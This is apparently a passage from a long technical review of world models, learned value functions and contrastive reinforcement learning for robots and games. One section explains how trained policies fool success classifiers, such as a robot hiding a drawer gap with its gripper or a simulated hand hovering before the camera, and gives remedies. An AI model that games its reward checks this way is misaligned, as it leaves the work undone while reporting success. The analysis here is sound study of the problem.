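Each laboratory tried each task only ten times, so small differences in the results may be due to chance. For example, V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, although placing a cup requires grasping it first. But the differences between V-JEPA 2-AC and the other systems on the placing tasks are too large to be due to chance.

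On the same graphics card, planning each action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and four minutes with Cosmos, even though the Cosmos planner examined only a tenth as many candidates. Predicting one result took about 0.3 seconds with Cosmos, compared with 0.002 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos might have done better with more time, but a single pick-and-place attempt already takes over an hour at four minutes per action.

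V-JEPA 2-AC needed a lot of help with the longer tasks. In the comparison with Cosmos it planned only one step ahead, so it had the same difficulty as the short-sighted planner at the drawer. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied two photographs as intermediate goals, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, and switched between goals on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

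Assran and colleagues trained the encoder without labels, but they judged their choices of data, network size and training length by average accuracy on six recognition tasks, including ImageNet. They also selected internet video to resemble datasets that other researchers had built largely for recognizing human activities. Recognition accuracy did not reliably predict robot success in the comparisons of frozen encoders, so a different measure might have led to a better encoder for planning.

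V-JEPA 2.1, a successor, aims for patch features with more explicit spatial structure. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) applies the frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder to generated images that show a robot what to do. It doesn't use the V-JEPA predictor, so its results concern the features, not this way of planning.

### Learning the encoder and the predictor together

A frozen encoder may lack something the task requires, and planning with DINOv2's patches is slow. Zhou and colleagues needed 53 seconds to produce one plan, using 100 candidates and ten rounds of resampling. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small encoder and a predictor together from raw images, with 15 million parameters in total. Training takes a few hours on one graphics card.

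To prevent collapse they added one term to the prediction loss:

$$L = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

$Z$ stands for the features of many images. SIGReg projects them onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a standard bell curve. If every image had the same features, the values along each direction would be identical, which is far from a bell curve, so the penalty would be large. The weight $\lambda$ is the only setting that needs much tuning. An earlier method, PLDM, also trained everything together but used seven loss terms.

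LeWorldModel turns each image into one list of 192 features, so the planner has about 200 times fewer items to process than with DINO-WM. Planning took less than a second and was up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM. LeWorldModel was better than DINO-WM at pushing the block and positioning the arm, and slightly worse at moving a cube in 3D. With an equal computing budget, it was also better at moving the cube.

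DINO-WM's encoder comparison attributed the loss of spatial detail to the use of a single list of features. But a single list worked well when the encoder had learned it by predicting the effects of actions, so the problem may be with lists trained for some other purpose.

Maes and colleagues also tested which changes produce a large prediction error in the model. Making an object jump to a random position raised the error significantly in all three environments. Changing an object's colour had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. Being more sensitive to position than to colour makes sense for moving objects around, and training an encoder on ImageNet labels does little to encourage it.

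LeWorldModel did worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM in the simplest environment, where a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that so little varies in this environment that it is hard to make 192-dimensional representations follow a Gaussian distribution. They also say that planning still works only over short horizons.

*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports another weakness, a "velocity blind spot" in officially released world models of this family. A planner that matches a single image may accept a drawer that is moving quickly through the goal position. The paper describes a fix that represents pose and motion separately and also improves planning. Giving the predictor several past images helps with part of the problem. In DINO-WM, using three images instead of one raised success with the block from 76% to 92%.

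### Training a policy inside the model

Sixteen seconds per action is far too slow for a video game that runs at 20 frames per second. The Dreamer programs plan in advance by training a policy on imagined experience. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the result and the reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy. After training, the policy acts without using the model to predict results. PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer, used model predictive control instead (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

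DreamerV3 (2023) represents each situation partly with categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). As in classification, the model predicts a probability for each value, but it learns what the values stand for instead of being given labels. Predicting probabilities for separate values lets it represent two possible futures separately instead of averaging them. The model also learns to reconstruct the image from its codes, which prevents collapse because identical codes could not produce different images.

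In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 became the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, with no human demonstrations. Every trained copy found one within 100 million steps of play. The researchers also blocked either the reward signals or the reconstruction signals from shaping DreamerV3's features, and found that it relied mostly on reconstruction.

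Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave up the categorical codes in its successor, Dreamer 4. They first train an encoder and decoder to fill in hidden parts of game images, then freeze the encoder, which outputs continuous numbers. A larger network learns to predict those numbers with a faster version of flow matching. (The policy still chooses mouse movements from 121 categories.)

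Dreamer 4 had to get a diamond in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It had only 2,541 hours of recorded human play to learn from, and getting a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour games. It made an iron pickaxe, a necessary step, in 29% of them, compared with 11% for a policy that started from Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, and learned by copying human play. Even without imagined practice, a copying policy did better with Dreamer 4's features than with Gemma 3's. This suggests that learning to predict video can be good preparation for acting, though Dreamer 4 had the advantage of training only on Minecraft video.

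Hafner and colleagues also asked a person to do 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, inside each of several models, which generated the game in response to mouse and keyboard input. The person completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, five in the large version of Oasis and none in Lucid. In Oasis, large structures appeared after the player placed a few blocks. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned what players usually build and was predicting that instead of the result of the actions it received.

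Most of this knowledge can come from video without recorded actions. A model given actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours got 85% of the benefit of having them all by one measure of image accuracy and 100% by another. With actions from only the game's ordinary landscape, it still got 76% and 80% of the benefit in two other regions that look completely different. This result and V-JEPA 2-AC's training on 62 hours of robot data suggest that a model can learn how things move from video alone, and needs relatively few recorded actions to learn what its controls do.

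Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, produces full images for a much wider range of worlds (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). It turns a text description into an environment that a user can explore at 24 frames per second. The environments stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and the model's memory of how places looked goes back about a minute. The researchers had an agent called SIMA pursue goals in these worlds but report no success rates, and they say that agents can perform only a limited range of actions.

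A system that generates video in real time is fast enough for training a policy but slow for planning by sampling. Comparing 800 futures of one second each would take it more than 13 minutes, unless many copies ran in parallel.

### Whether to predict features or images

In 2022, Yann LeCun argued for predicting features with a design he called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel follow this design, and DINO-WM, which he co-wrote, applies the same idea with an existing encoder. In his wider design for an intelligent machine, a perception module estimates the state, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores those results, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost.

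His main argument is that much of what a camera records is either unpredictable or irrelevant. When a robot opens a drawer in front of a window, the leaves outside move in ways that no model could predict. If a network has to predict the image, training penalizes it for every leaf it gets wrong, so it uses capacity to reduce that penalty. A network that predicts features can ignore the leaves because its encoder can discard them. The survey *World Models* describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant instead of reconstructing every detail.

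Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, dispute nearly every part of this programme.

They accept the concern about unpredictable details but doubt that removing the decoder solves the problem. Without a decoder, nothing ties the features directly to what the camera recorded, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned useful dynamics or partly collapsed. They prove that the feature-prediction loss has a solution in which all features are constant, and argue that the extra terms that prevent this are hard to tune and understand. LeWorldModel, published later, weakens the objection about tuning because it has only one important setting and trains smoothly. But its poor result in the two-room environment shows that the extra term can hurt performance.

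They also object to how JEPA handles uncertainty. Its predictor returns a single list of features for each action, which they describe as a probability distribution with all its weight on one point. If a ball may bounce left or right, the predictor averages the features of the two outcomes, much as a pixel predictor averages their pixels. The encoder can avoid this by discarding the ball's direction, because the loss rewards only predictability, even when the task needs the discarded information. Ignoring the motion of a leaf outside the window is harmless, but a robot that has to catch the ball needs to know its direction.

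LeCun's side also prefers continuous features to tokens, partly because a planner can then improve its actions by following gradients. In DINO-WM, however, following gradients succeeded only 28% of the time with the block, compared with 86% for sampling. Xing and colleagues argue that tokens are more stable for reasoning, and prove that sequences of tokens can distinguish any two inputs that differ by more than a chosen amount. Lengthening the sequences achieves this far more efficiently than enlarging the vocabulary. For example, specifying a cup's position to the nearest millimetre within a cubic metre takes either one token from a vocabulary of a billion or nine tokens from a vocabulary of ten digits. The proof does not show that a network could easily learn to predict the tokens.

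Xing and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which a diffusion model handles fine sensory detail, a next-token predictor handles more abstract codes, and a language model does long-term planning. A decoder keeps all the levels tied to observations. Xing and colleagues leave the results of their system to a separate paper.

The experiments so far don't settle the argument. When Zhou and colleagues let errors in the reconstructed image also train DINO-WM's predictor, success with the block fell from 92% to 80%. This supports LeCun's position, but only weakly, because it is one task and the gap could be chance if they used the usual 50 attempts. The comparison between V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos supports him more strongly on speed. It is weaker evidence about what to predict, because the two models also differ in size and training data, and Cosmos itself generates compressed features before turning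 them into images. Evidence against his position comes from both Dreamer programs, which learned their features by reconstructing images and went on to do things that no feature-only model has been shown to do. The best choice may also depend on how a system uses the model, because slow predictions are less of a problem for imagined practice than for a planner that has to compare hundreds of futures before each move.

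### How prediction errors ruin plans

To plan several steps ahead, a model has to use its own predictions as inputs, so each error affects the steps after it. Suppose each prediction adds a new error of 1 mm, and the world multiplies any existing error by a factor $g$ at each step:

$$e_{k+1} = g\,e_k + 1$$

| Factor $g$ | Error after 5 steps (mm) | After 10 steps (mm) | After 20 steps (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
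| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 |

Each prediction step multiplies the existing error by some factor. The factor is below 1 for a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, because the marble ends up in the same place wherever it starts, and above 1 for a pencil balanced on its tip. Supporters of JEPA argue that errors compound exponentially in models that generate one token at a time. Xing and colleagues reply that a JEPA model has the same problem because it also uses its own predictions as input. They add that some facts remain predictable even in chaotic systems, such as whether water will spill. The paper on V-JEPA 2, a JEPA model, also lists accumulating error as a limit on long plans.

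In DINO-WM, the program either carried out a whole plan without new observations or replanned as it went. Replanning raised the success rate from 80% to 98% in mazes, from 74% to 96% in wall tasks and from 86% to 90% in block tasks. Some of the gain may come from the additional searching rather than from correcting wrong predictions.

Other remedies change the model. DINO-WM predicts five time steps at once in most environments, so a 25-step task takes only five predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC trains partly on two-step predictions, where the second step starts from the model's own output. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the past frames it receives, so that small flaws in its own images affect its predictions less. *H-JEPA* (2026) pursues hierarchical world models, in which a higher level can plan in longer steps.

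Planning also makes prediction errors worse, because it tends to choose action sequences that the model overrates. Suppose every candidate sequence would leave the drawer 10 cm from its goal, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The best-looking of ten candidates will appear to finish about 7 cm from the goal, and the best-looking of 1,000 will appear to finish about 3.5 cm from it. A more thorough search therefore makes the chosen plan look better without improving its actual result.

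Gaps in the training data are more dangerous than random errors because they can lead a planner to make the same mistake repeatedly. If the model has learned from demonstrators who pulled only unlocked drawers, it will predict that pulling a locked drawer opens it, and the planner will choose to pull. Replanning won't help, since the model will make the same prediction after every failed pull. In a well-known case from 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a program to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the game Doom. The program found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing at all, but they didn't work in the real game.

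The usual defence against prediction errors is to keep plans close to the training data. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner considers only movements of up to about 13 cm, because larger ones are rare in the recordings. During Dreamer 4's imagined practice, a penalty discourages the policy from straying far from the human behaviour it learned to copy. Dreamer 4 also trains its predictor on ordinary play, because training it on clips chosen for the player's success would make its predictions too optimistic. Keeping plans close to the training data may prevent a system from ever finding a good plan that no demonstrator tried.

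Finally, a model can predict most of an image accurately and still be poor for planning. In DINO-WM's wall task, Zhou and colleagues turned each model's predicted features back into images and measured how much they differed from the real ones. The model with the label-trained ResNet had a difference of 0.002, but planning with it succeeded only 12% of the time. The model with DINOv2's patches had a similar difference, 0.0016, and succeeded 96% of the time. The model with DINOv2's single summary had a larger difference, 0.004, but still succeeded 58% of the time. The walls and floor fill most of the picture and don't move, so a model can get nearly every pixel right while misplacing the dot that the planner has to steer.

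Predicting features reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The training loss still adds up errors over all the features, whether they describe the drawer or the curtains. The planning cost function has the same defect, because it compares the whole predicted scene with the whole goal photograph. If someone draws the curtains after taking the photograph, the predicted scene won't match it even when the drawer is in exactly the right position. One alternative is to train the model to predict only quantities that matter for the decision, as the game-playing program MuZero does by predicting rewards, values and moves.

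## Using classifiers to judge which outcomes are good and reachable

A program can use a classifier to judge only whether a drawer is shut, rather than compare the whole scene with a photograph of the goal. Researchers also use classifiers to estimate how much reward an action will bring in the long run and to work out which actions make a given goal more likely.

### Success classifiers and how policies fool them

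To build a success classifier, engineers photograph the task finished and unfinished, label each photograph "done" or "not done", and train a network on them with cross-entropy. While the robot practises, the network's probability of "done" serves as the reward. This is recognition training in the narrow sense, with people supplying the categories, and it is probably the most direct way for skill at labelling images to help a robot learn to act. The classifier only scores results and contains no information about how objects such as drawers move, so reinforcement learning has to find the movements.

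Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, even when the classifier's score is wrong. Suppose the classifier gives shut drawers a 0.95 probability of being shut and open ones 0.05, and relies on the dark gap above an open drawer to tell them apart. None of its training photographs shows a gripper in front of the gap. The robot can push the drawer, which shuts it 60% of the time, or hold its gripper over the gap, which might lead the classifier to score the open drawer as shut.

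| Behaviour | Drawer really shut | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push the drawer | 60% of attempts | 0.59 |
| Cover the gap with the gripper | never | 0.90 |

The robot learns to cover the gap. The classifier might still be 99% accurate on the engineers' new photographs, because accuracy is an average over the situations people thought to photograph. Training pushes the policy towards situations the classifier gets wrong. The same selection effect makes a planner choose action sequences whose value its model overestimates.

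Something similar happened in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using a reward learned from people's judgements of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp from that angle.

One remedy is to keep retraining the classifier, adding images from the robot's own attempts as examples of "not done". With equal numbers of success photographs and robot images, the best possible output for an image $x$ is

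$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{success}}(x)}{p_{\text{success}}(x) + p_{\text{robot}}(x)}$$

where each $p$ is how often $x$ occurs in that set. A gripper covering the gap never occurs among the success photographs, so its score falls to 0. Real successes also end up in the "not done" set, but they occur among the success photographs too. If the robot produces them exactly as often as the photographs contain them, their score is 0.5, which is still well above 0.

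With this remedy, the classifier rewards only successes that resemble the photographs, so it may reject a drawer that the robot has shut properly in different lighting. Engineers can do without a learned classifier when a program can check the result exactly, as with the final answer to a maths problem, but nobody has an exact test for whether a kitchen is tidy.

### Turning a value into a classification problem

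A success classifier scores the current situation, but a program also has to judge attempts that are still in progress, and it can use a value function to do this. If an attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount for delay, the value of a situation is the probability of eventual success, which a binary classifier can learn. In most tasks the total reward can take many values, and programs usually learn to predict it by minimizing squared error.

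Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, investigated whether programs would learn better if they treated every value as a classification problem. Many of their experiments use Q-learning. When a program takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, Q-learning trains $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The target includes an estimate from the network itself (in practice, from a slightly older copy), so it is noisy and changes as the network learns.

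The classification version divides the possible values into bins with centres $z_1, \dots, z_m$. The network outputs one score per bin, softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$, and the value is the mean, $Q = \sum_i p_i z_i$. Training converts the target $y$ into probabilities $q_i$ over the same bins and minimizes the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$.

There are several ways to convert the target. Suppose it is 0.37 and the bins are 0.1 apart.

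| Method | Bin 0.1 | Bin 0.2 | Bin 0.3 | Bin 0.4 | Bin 0.5 | Bin 0.6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.002 | 0.053 | 0.340 | 0.462 | 0.135 | 0.008 | 0.37 |

The one-hot method puts all the probability on the nearest bin, so it rounds 0.37 up to 0.40. These rounding errors can build up because each estimate becomes part of the target for an earlier state.

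The two-hot method divides the probability between the two neighbouring bins so that the mean is exact. The target is 0.07 above the lower bin and 0.03 below the upper one, so the lower bin gets $0.03/0.1 = 0.3$ and the upper one gets 0.7. (The formula printed in the paper appears to have these weights swapped, which would give a mean of 0.33.)

HL-Gauss, which Imani and White introduced in 2018, centres a bell curve on 0.37 and gives each bin the area of the curve that lies within it. The table uses a standard deviation of 0.075, or three quarters of a bin, the setting Farebrother and colleagues usually chose. Spreading the probability this way partly compensates for cross-entropy treating categories as unordered. With HL-Gauss targets, a network that puts some probability on 0.5 has a lower loss than one that puts the same amount on 0.9.

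### What changes when only the loss changes

Farebrother and colleagues took existing programs and replaced squared error with HL-Gauss. These are some of the gains they report.

| Task | Network | Result compared with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Atari games, learned separately | convolutional network with several "expert" modules | about 30% higher score |
| Many Atari games or variants, learned by one network | 101-layer ResNet | 1.8 to 2.1 times the score |
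| The word-guessing game Wordle | transformer, 125 million parameters | about 40% better |
| Grasping 17 kitchen objects, simulated robot | transformer, 60 million parameters | 67% higher peak performance |

(They also trained chess networks on binned values, where HL-Gauss did better than one-hot targets.)

The advantage was particularly clear with large networks. One program had to learn 63 variants of the Atari game Asteroids. With squared error, its performance fell sharply as the network grew, but with HL-Gauss it improved slightly even beyond 18 layers.

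But cross-entropy wasn't enough by itself. When programs learned 60 Atari games separately, the two-hot version did worse than squared error. Farebrother and colleagues think this is because two-hot targets don't spread enough probability to neighbouring bins. The result is a little surprising because the successful programs MuZero and DreamerV3 use two-hot targets. Those programs differ from the ones in this test in many other ways, so two-hot targets may work better in them.

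Further experiments looked for the source of HL-Gauss's advantage.

| Change to the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the bins and softmax, but train the mean with squared error | no gain over ordinary squared error |
| Add random noise to the rewards | scores fall more slowly with HL-Gauss |
| Remove the randomness from the games | HL-Gauss and squared error do about equally well |
| Learn the value of one fixed policy from recorded play | most of the advantage of HL-Gauss disappears |

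Cross-entropy seems to help mainly when targets are noisy or keep changing, as is usual in reinforcement learning. There is less reason to expect a benefit when targets are exact and fixed.

The loss also affected the features the networks learned. Farebrother and colleagues froze networks that had learned to play Atari and trained a new policy using a single layer on top. Policies built on features from HL-Gauss networks did best. But among the encoders for robot control, the one trained to classify photographs was among the worst. A classification loss can therefore produce good features for acting when the classes are ranges of future reward instead of names of objects.

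Some newer control programs have adopted the method. Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, use HL-Gauss to train simulated robots on more than 30 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. They tested several recent improvements to value learning and found that classification and normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range) had a strong effect, while extra prediction tasks added little. Their program learns the value of its current policy, which changes throughout training. The targets therefore still move, unlike in the fixed-policy case, where the advantage mostly disappeared.

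### Judging unfinished solutions to maths problems

*Start Classifying* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The main experiment trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to solve competition problems. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A second network, called the critic, reads each unfinished solution and estimates the probability $V$ that the final answer will be right. The training algorithm, PPO, then compares the result $G$ with this estimate:

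$$A_t = G - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the solution up to token $t$. Training makes the next token more likely in that context if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. For a correct answer, $A_t$ should be 0.9 at a position with a 10% chance of success and 0.1 at a position with a 90% chance.

The model gains nothing from text that raises this critic's estimate without improving the solution. The checker still scores a wrong answer 0, and the higher estimate is subtracted from the credit for later tokens.

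The experiment changed how the critic learned and kept the rest of the training procedure the same. Each trained model then made 256 attempts at every problem in five sets. The table shows the average percentage of correct attempts and the percentage of problems with at least one correct attempt.

| Critic | Correct attempts (%) | Problems solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 4.62 | 40.74 |
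| Squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Two bins (success or failure) | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| One-hot, 101 bins | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| Two-hot, 101 bins | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| HL-Gauss, 101 bins | 18.74 | 48.06 |

On average, HL-Gauss scored nearly three points higher than squared error, while the one-hot and two-bin critics scored slightly lower. But every critic trained by classification led to a model that could solve more of the problems at least once. Training with squared error made the model far more reliable but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts.

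The paper attributes the difference to overconfidence in the squared-error critic, which overestimated the chance of success for unfinished solutions that would probably fail. The researchers estimated the true chance by having the model complete each solution 256 times. If the true chance is 10% and the critic estimates 50%, a rare success gets a credit of 0.5 instead of 0.9, so the model learns less from it. On one set of problems, the average credit was +0.23 for successes and −0.60 for failures with the squared-error critic, compared with +0.46 and −0.47 with HL-Gauss.

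This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't claim to prove it. In the simplest form of this kind of training, an error in $V$ adds noise to the updates without changing their average direction, so it isn't obvious that the imbalance itself causes the harm.

The differences between the classification critics are also hard to interpret. Every target here is 0 or 1. With 101 bins, a two-hot target for a failure puts about 92% of the probability on one bin and 8% on its neighbour, which is almost the same as a one-hot target. Yet the average scores for two-hot and one-hot targets differ by 2.7 points. Either training is very sensitive to small changes in the targets or some of the difference is due to chance, and the scores are reported without margins of error. Making the HL-Gauss bell curve a third wider lowered the average from 18.74 to 17.00, which fits either explanation.

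HL-Gauss also beat squared error in other settings, which strengthens the case for it. The average rose from 15.33 to 17.18 with a 4-billion-parameter model, from 37.45 to 39.15 on maths problems with a code interpreter, and from 44.91 to 47.13 on questions that require searching for information. All the models belong to the Qwen family and are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

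### Why log-loss can lead to better decisions

A program that always picks the action with the highest predicted value loses reward when prediction errors change which action ranks highest. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average size of the errors gives a tighter bound on this lost reward than the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives a lot of weight to large errors in rare situations, even though those errors have little effect on the total reward.

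Training on the absolute error instead would teach the network to predict the median rather than the mean. An action that earns 1 with a probability of 40% and otherwise earns nothing has a median of 0, so the program would choose an action that always earns 0.1 over it.

Ayoub and colleagues therefore recommend log-loss, the two-category form of cross-entropy:

$$\ell(x, y) = -y \ln x - (1-y)\ln(1-x)$$

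Here $x$ is the prediction and $y$ is the observed reward, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Like squared error, log-loss is lowest on average when $x$ is the mean reward. But it is more sensitive to small errors near 0 and 1.

An example from the proof shows why this matters. Suppose there are 100 recorded cases. In 99, the situation is ordinary and the reward is always 0.995. The other case is a rare situation in which the reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the recorded reward was 0. The program must choose between two value functions, A and B, of which A is correct.

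| | Value function A | Value function B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, ordinary situation | 0.995 | 0.962 |
| Prediction, rare situation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total squared error | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Total log-loss, minus the unavoidable part | 0.69 | 2.35 |

B scores better under squared error because a single unlucky case outweighs small errors in the other 99. A scores better under log-loss, which treats the difference between 0.995 and 0.962 as large because 0.962 is more than seven times as far from a perfect reward.

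The general result concerns tasks where the best policy earns an average reward $v^*$ close to the maximum of 1. For a program that learns from $n$ examples with log-loss, the lost reward is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-v^*)\,C}{n}} + \frac{C}{n}$$

apart from constant factors, where $C$ depends on the number of actions and of candidate value functions. If $v^*$ is very close to 1, the first term almost vanishes and the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With squared error, the prediction errors can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, even in such a task. Multiplying the data by 100 would then reduce the errors only by a factor of 10.

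The experimental support is limited. Ayoub and colleagues tested one task, balancing a pole, with value functions that add up weighted features. Log-loss did better than squared error with a small set of features. With a larger set, all the losses eventually performed about equally well, although log-loss learned fastest.

The theory doesn't directly explain the results with language models. It assumes the program picks the action with the highest predicted value, whereas PPO uses the critic only to adjust how much credit each action gets. The two-bin critic was also trained with this same log-loss, but it didn't raise the average score.

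The classes for the value functions in these experiments are success, failure or ranges of reward. The targets came from the programs' own experience or from recorded play, not from object labels. The experiments are therefore good evidence for the classification loss, at least when its targets are smoothed, but not for training on object recognition. Most of them changed little besides the loss, so they are also some of the cleanest tests of it.

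### Learning which outcomes an action makes more likely

A robot can learn what its actions lead to without rewards, by training a classifier on labelled examples made from recordings of its behaviour. Each example combines a state and an action from one recording with a second state. The example is labelled "followed" if the second state comes from later in the same recording, and "random" if it is drawn at random from all the recordings. To tell the two apart, the classifier has to learn which outcomes tend to follow which actions. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned this into a complete method for reaching goals, called contrastive reinforcement learning.

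We can work out what a perfect classifier would learn. Fix a state $s$, an action $a$ and a possible goal $g$. Among the examples that really followed, $g$ occurs with probability $p(g \mid s,a)$. Among the random ones, it occurs with probability $p(g)$. If there are equal numbers of both and the classifier gives "followed" a probability of $D$, the contribution of $g$ to the average loss is proportional to

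$$-\,p(g \mid s,a)\,\ln D \;-\; p(g)\,\ln(1-D)$$

The slope with respect to $D$ is zero when $p(g \mid s,a)/D = p(g)/(1-D)$, and rearranging this gives

$$\frac{D}{1-D} = \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

The classifier's odds measure how much more likely the goal is after this action than in general. Suppose a robot at a junction needs to reach the kitchen. It later gets there 20% of the time after going left, 5% of the time after going right, and 10% of the time overall.

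| Action | Chance of the kitchen afterwards | Chance overall | Classifier's output $D$ | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Right | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The robot should go left. The odds differ by a factor of four, as the chances do, because both chances are divided by the same overall chance. The program therefore never has to estimate how common each goal is, which would be very hard if the goals were camera images.

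"Later" here means a random number of steps ahead, with smaller numbers more likely. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average is 100 steps. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that $p(g \mid s,a)$ is then exactly the $Q$ function for a reward based on the probability of reaching the goal at the next step. So the classifier provides a value function without a hand-specified reward or a world model that predicts the states in between.

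The method uses two encoders, one for the state and action and one for the goal. The score is the dot product of the feature vectors they produce. A separate policy network learns to choose actions that give the goal a high score.

This resembles MoCo, which gives similar features to altered copies of the same photograph, but here a situation and an action get features similar to those of the states they lead to. A later state from the same recording shows what an action such as a push does, which cropping a photograph or changing its colours can't show.

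### What contrastive reinforcement learning can do

Eysenbach and colleagues compared contrastive reinforcement learning with other methods on simulated tasks such as pushing objects, moving them between bins and walking through mazes. When the programs received the state directly, only contrastive reinforcement learning solved the hardest task, picking up an object in one bin and placing it in another. When they received camera images instead, it succeeded less than half the time at pushing and at moving objects between bins, but the other methods made no progress on either. Adding extra training on image features to a standard program helped less than replacing its value function with the contrastive classifier.

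A program that directly modelled the probability of future states did best in one maze, where the goal was just a pair of coordinates. This fits the idea that avoiding a full prediction helps most when outcomes are complicated.

They also tested learning from recordings alone, using a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. They trained the policy partly on the classifier's score and partly on copying recorded actions. Training only on copying is an existing method, which learns to repeat the actions that led to each goal. The table gives success rates in percent for both methods and for IQL, which learns values from rewards.

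| Maze and data | Copying for each goal | Copying plus classifier | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.4 | 79.8 | 87.5 |
| Small, diverse | 60.9 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| Medium, play | 58.1 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 67.3 | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| Large, play | 32.4 | 48.6 | 39.6 |
| Large, diverse | 36.9 | 54.1 | 47.5 |

The classifier outperformed copying by 4 to 17 points in every maze. The comparison with IQL is less clear because the differences in the medium mazes could be due to chance, and IQL did not have the advantage of treating later states as goals.

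Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge a theoretical flaw in the method. Its data come from attempts to reach many different goals, so the classifier learns how often the robot ends up in the kitchen on average, including when it was trying to go elsewhere. If the right-hand corridor also leads to the kitchen, but the robot has mostly used it on the way to the garage, the classifier will underrate turning right. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, with a perfect classifier and a finite number of states and actions, the policy improves if the program discards examples in which the original goal made a large difference to the robot's behaviour. But this sometimes made performance worse, so their main experiments leave it out.

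Recordings of demonstrators who pulled only unlocked drawers would mislead this classifier, as they would a world model. A robot that collects its own data can correct the error, because it will sometimes pull a locked drawer and record that nothing happened.

### Networks with up to 1,000 layers

Networks for reinforcement learning typically have only two to five layers when they receive the state directly. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive networks with up to 1,024 layers. Their classifier receives a state, an action and many candidate later states, and has to pick the one that followed. It uses the same softmax and cross-entropy loss as an ImageNet network, with the candidate states as the categories.

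The simulated robots had to reach goals without demonstrations or a reward designed by people. Wang and colleagues scored each program by how many of 1,000 time steps the robot spent near its goal. Deeper networks scored two to five times as high as four-layer networks on tasks that involved moving objects, more than 20 times as high in some long mazes, and more than 50 times as high on tasks with a humanoid. They did better than all five alternative methods on eight of the ten tasks.

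The largest improvement factors partly reflect how badly the small networks did. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal with four layers, but walked upright with 16. Scores often jumped at a particular depth, such as eight layers in one maze and 64 in another, instead of rising steadily.

Increasing depth also helped more than increasing width. A network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 2,048 units in all three environments where Wang and colleagues compared them, although the wider network had many times more parameters.

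Princeton University's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning* describes simulated humanoids controlled by 256-layer networks catapulting themselves over a maze wall instead of walking around it. They did reach the goal, so this isn't a case of fooling a classifier, but the maneuver would probably wreck a real robot.

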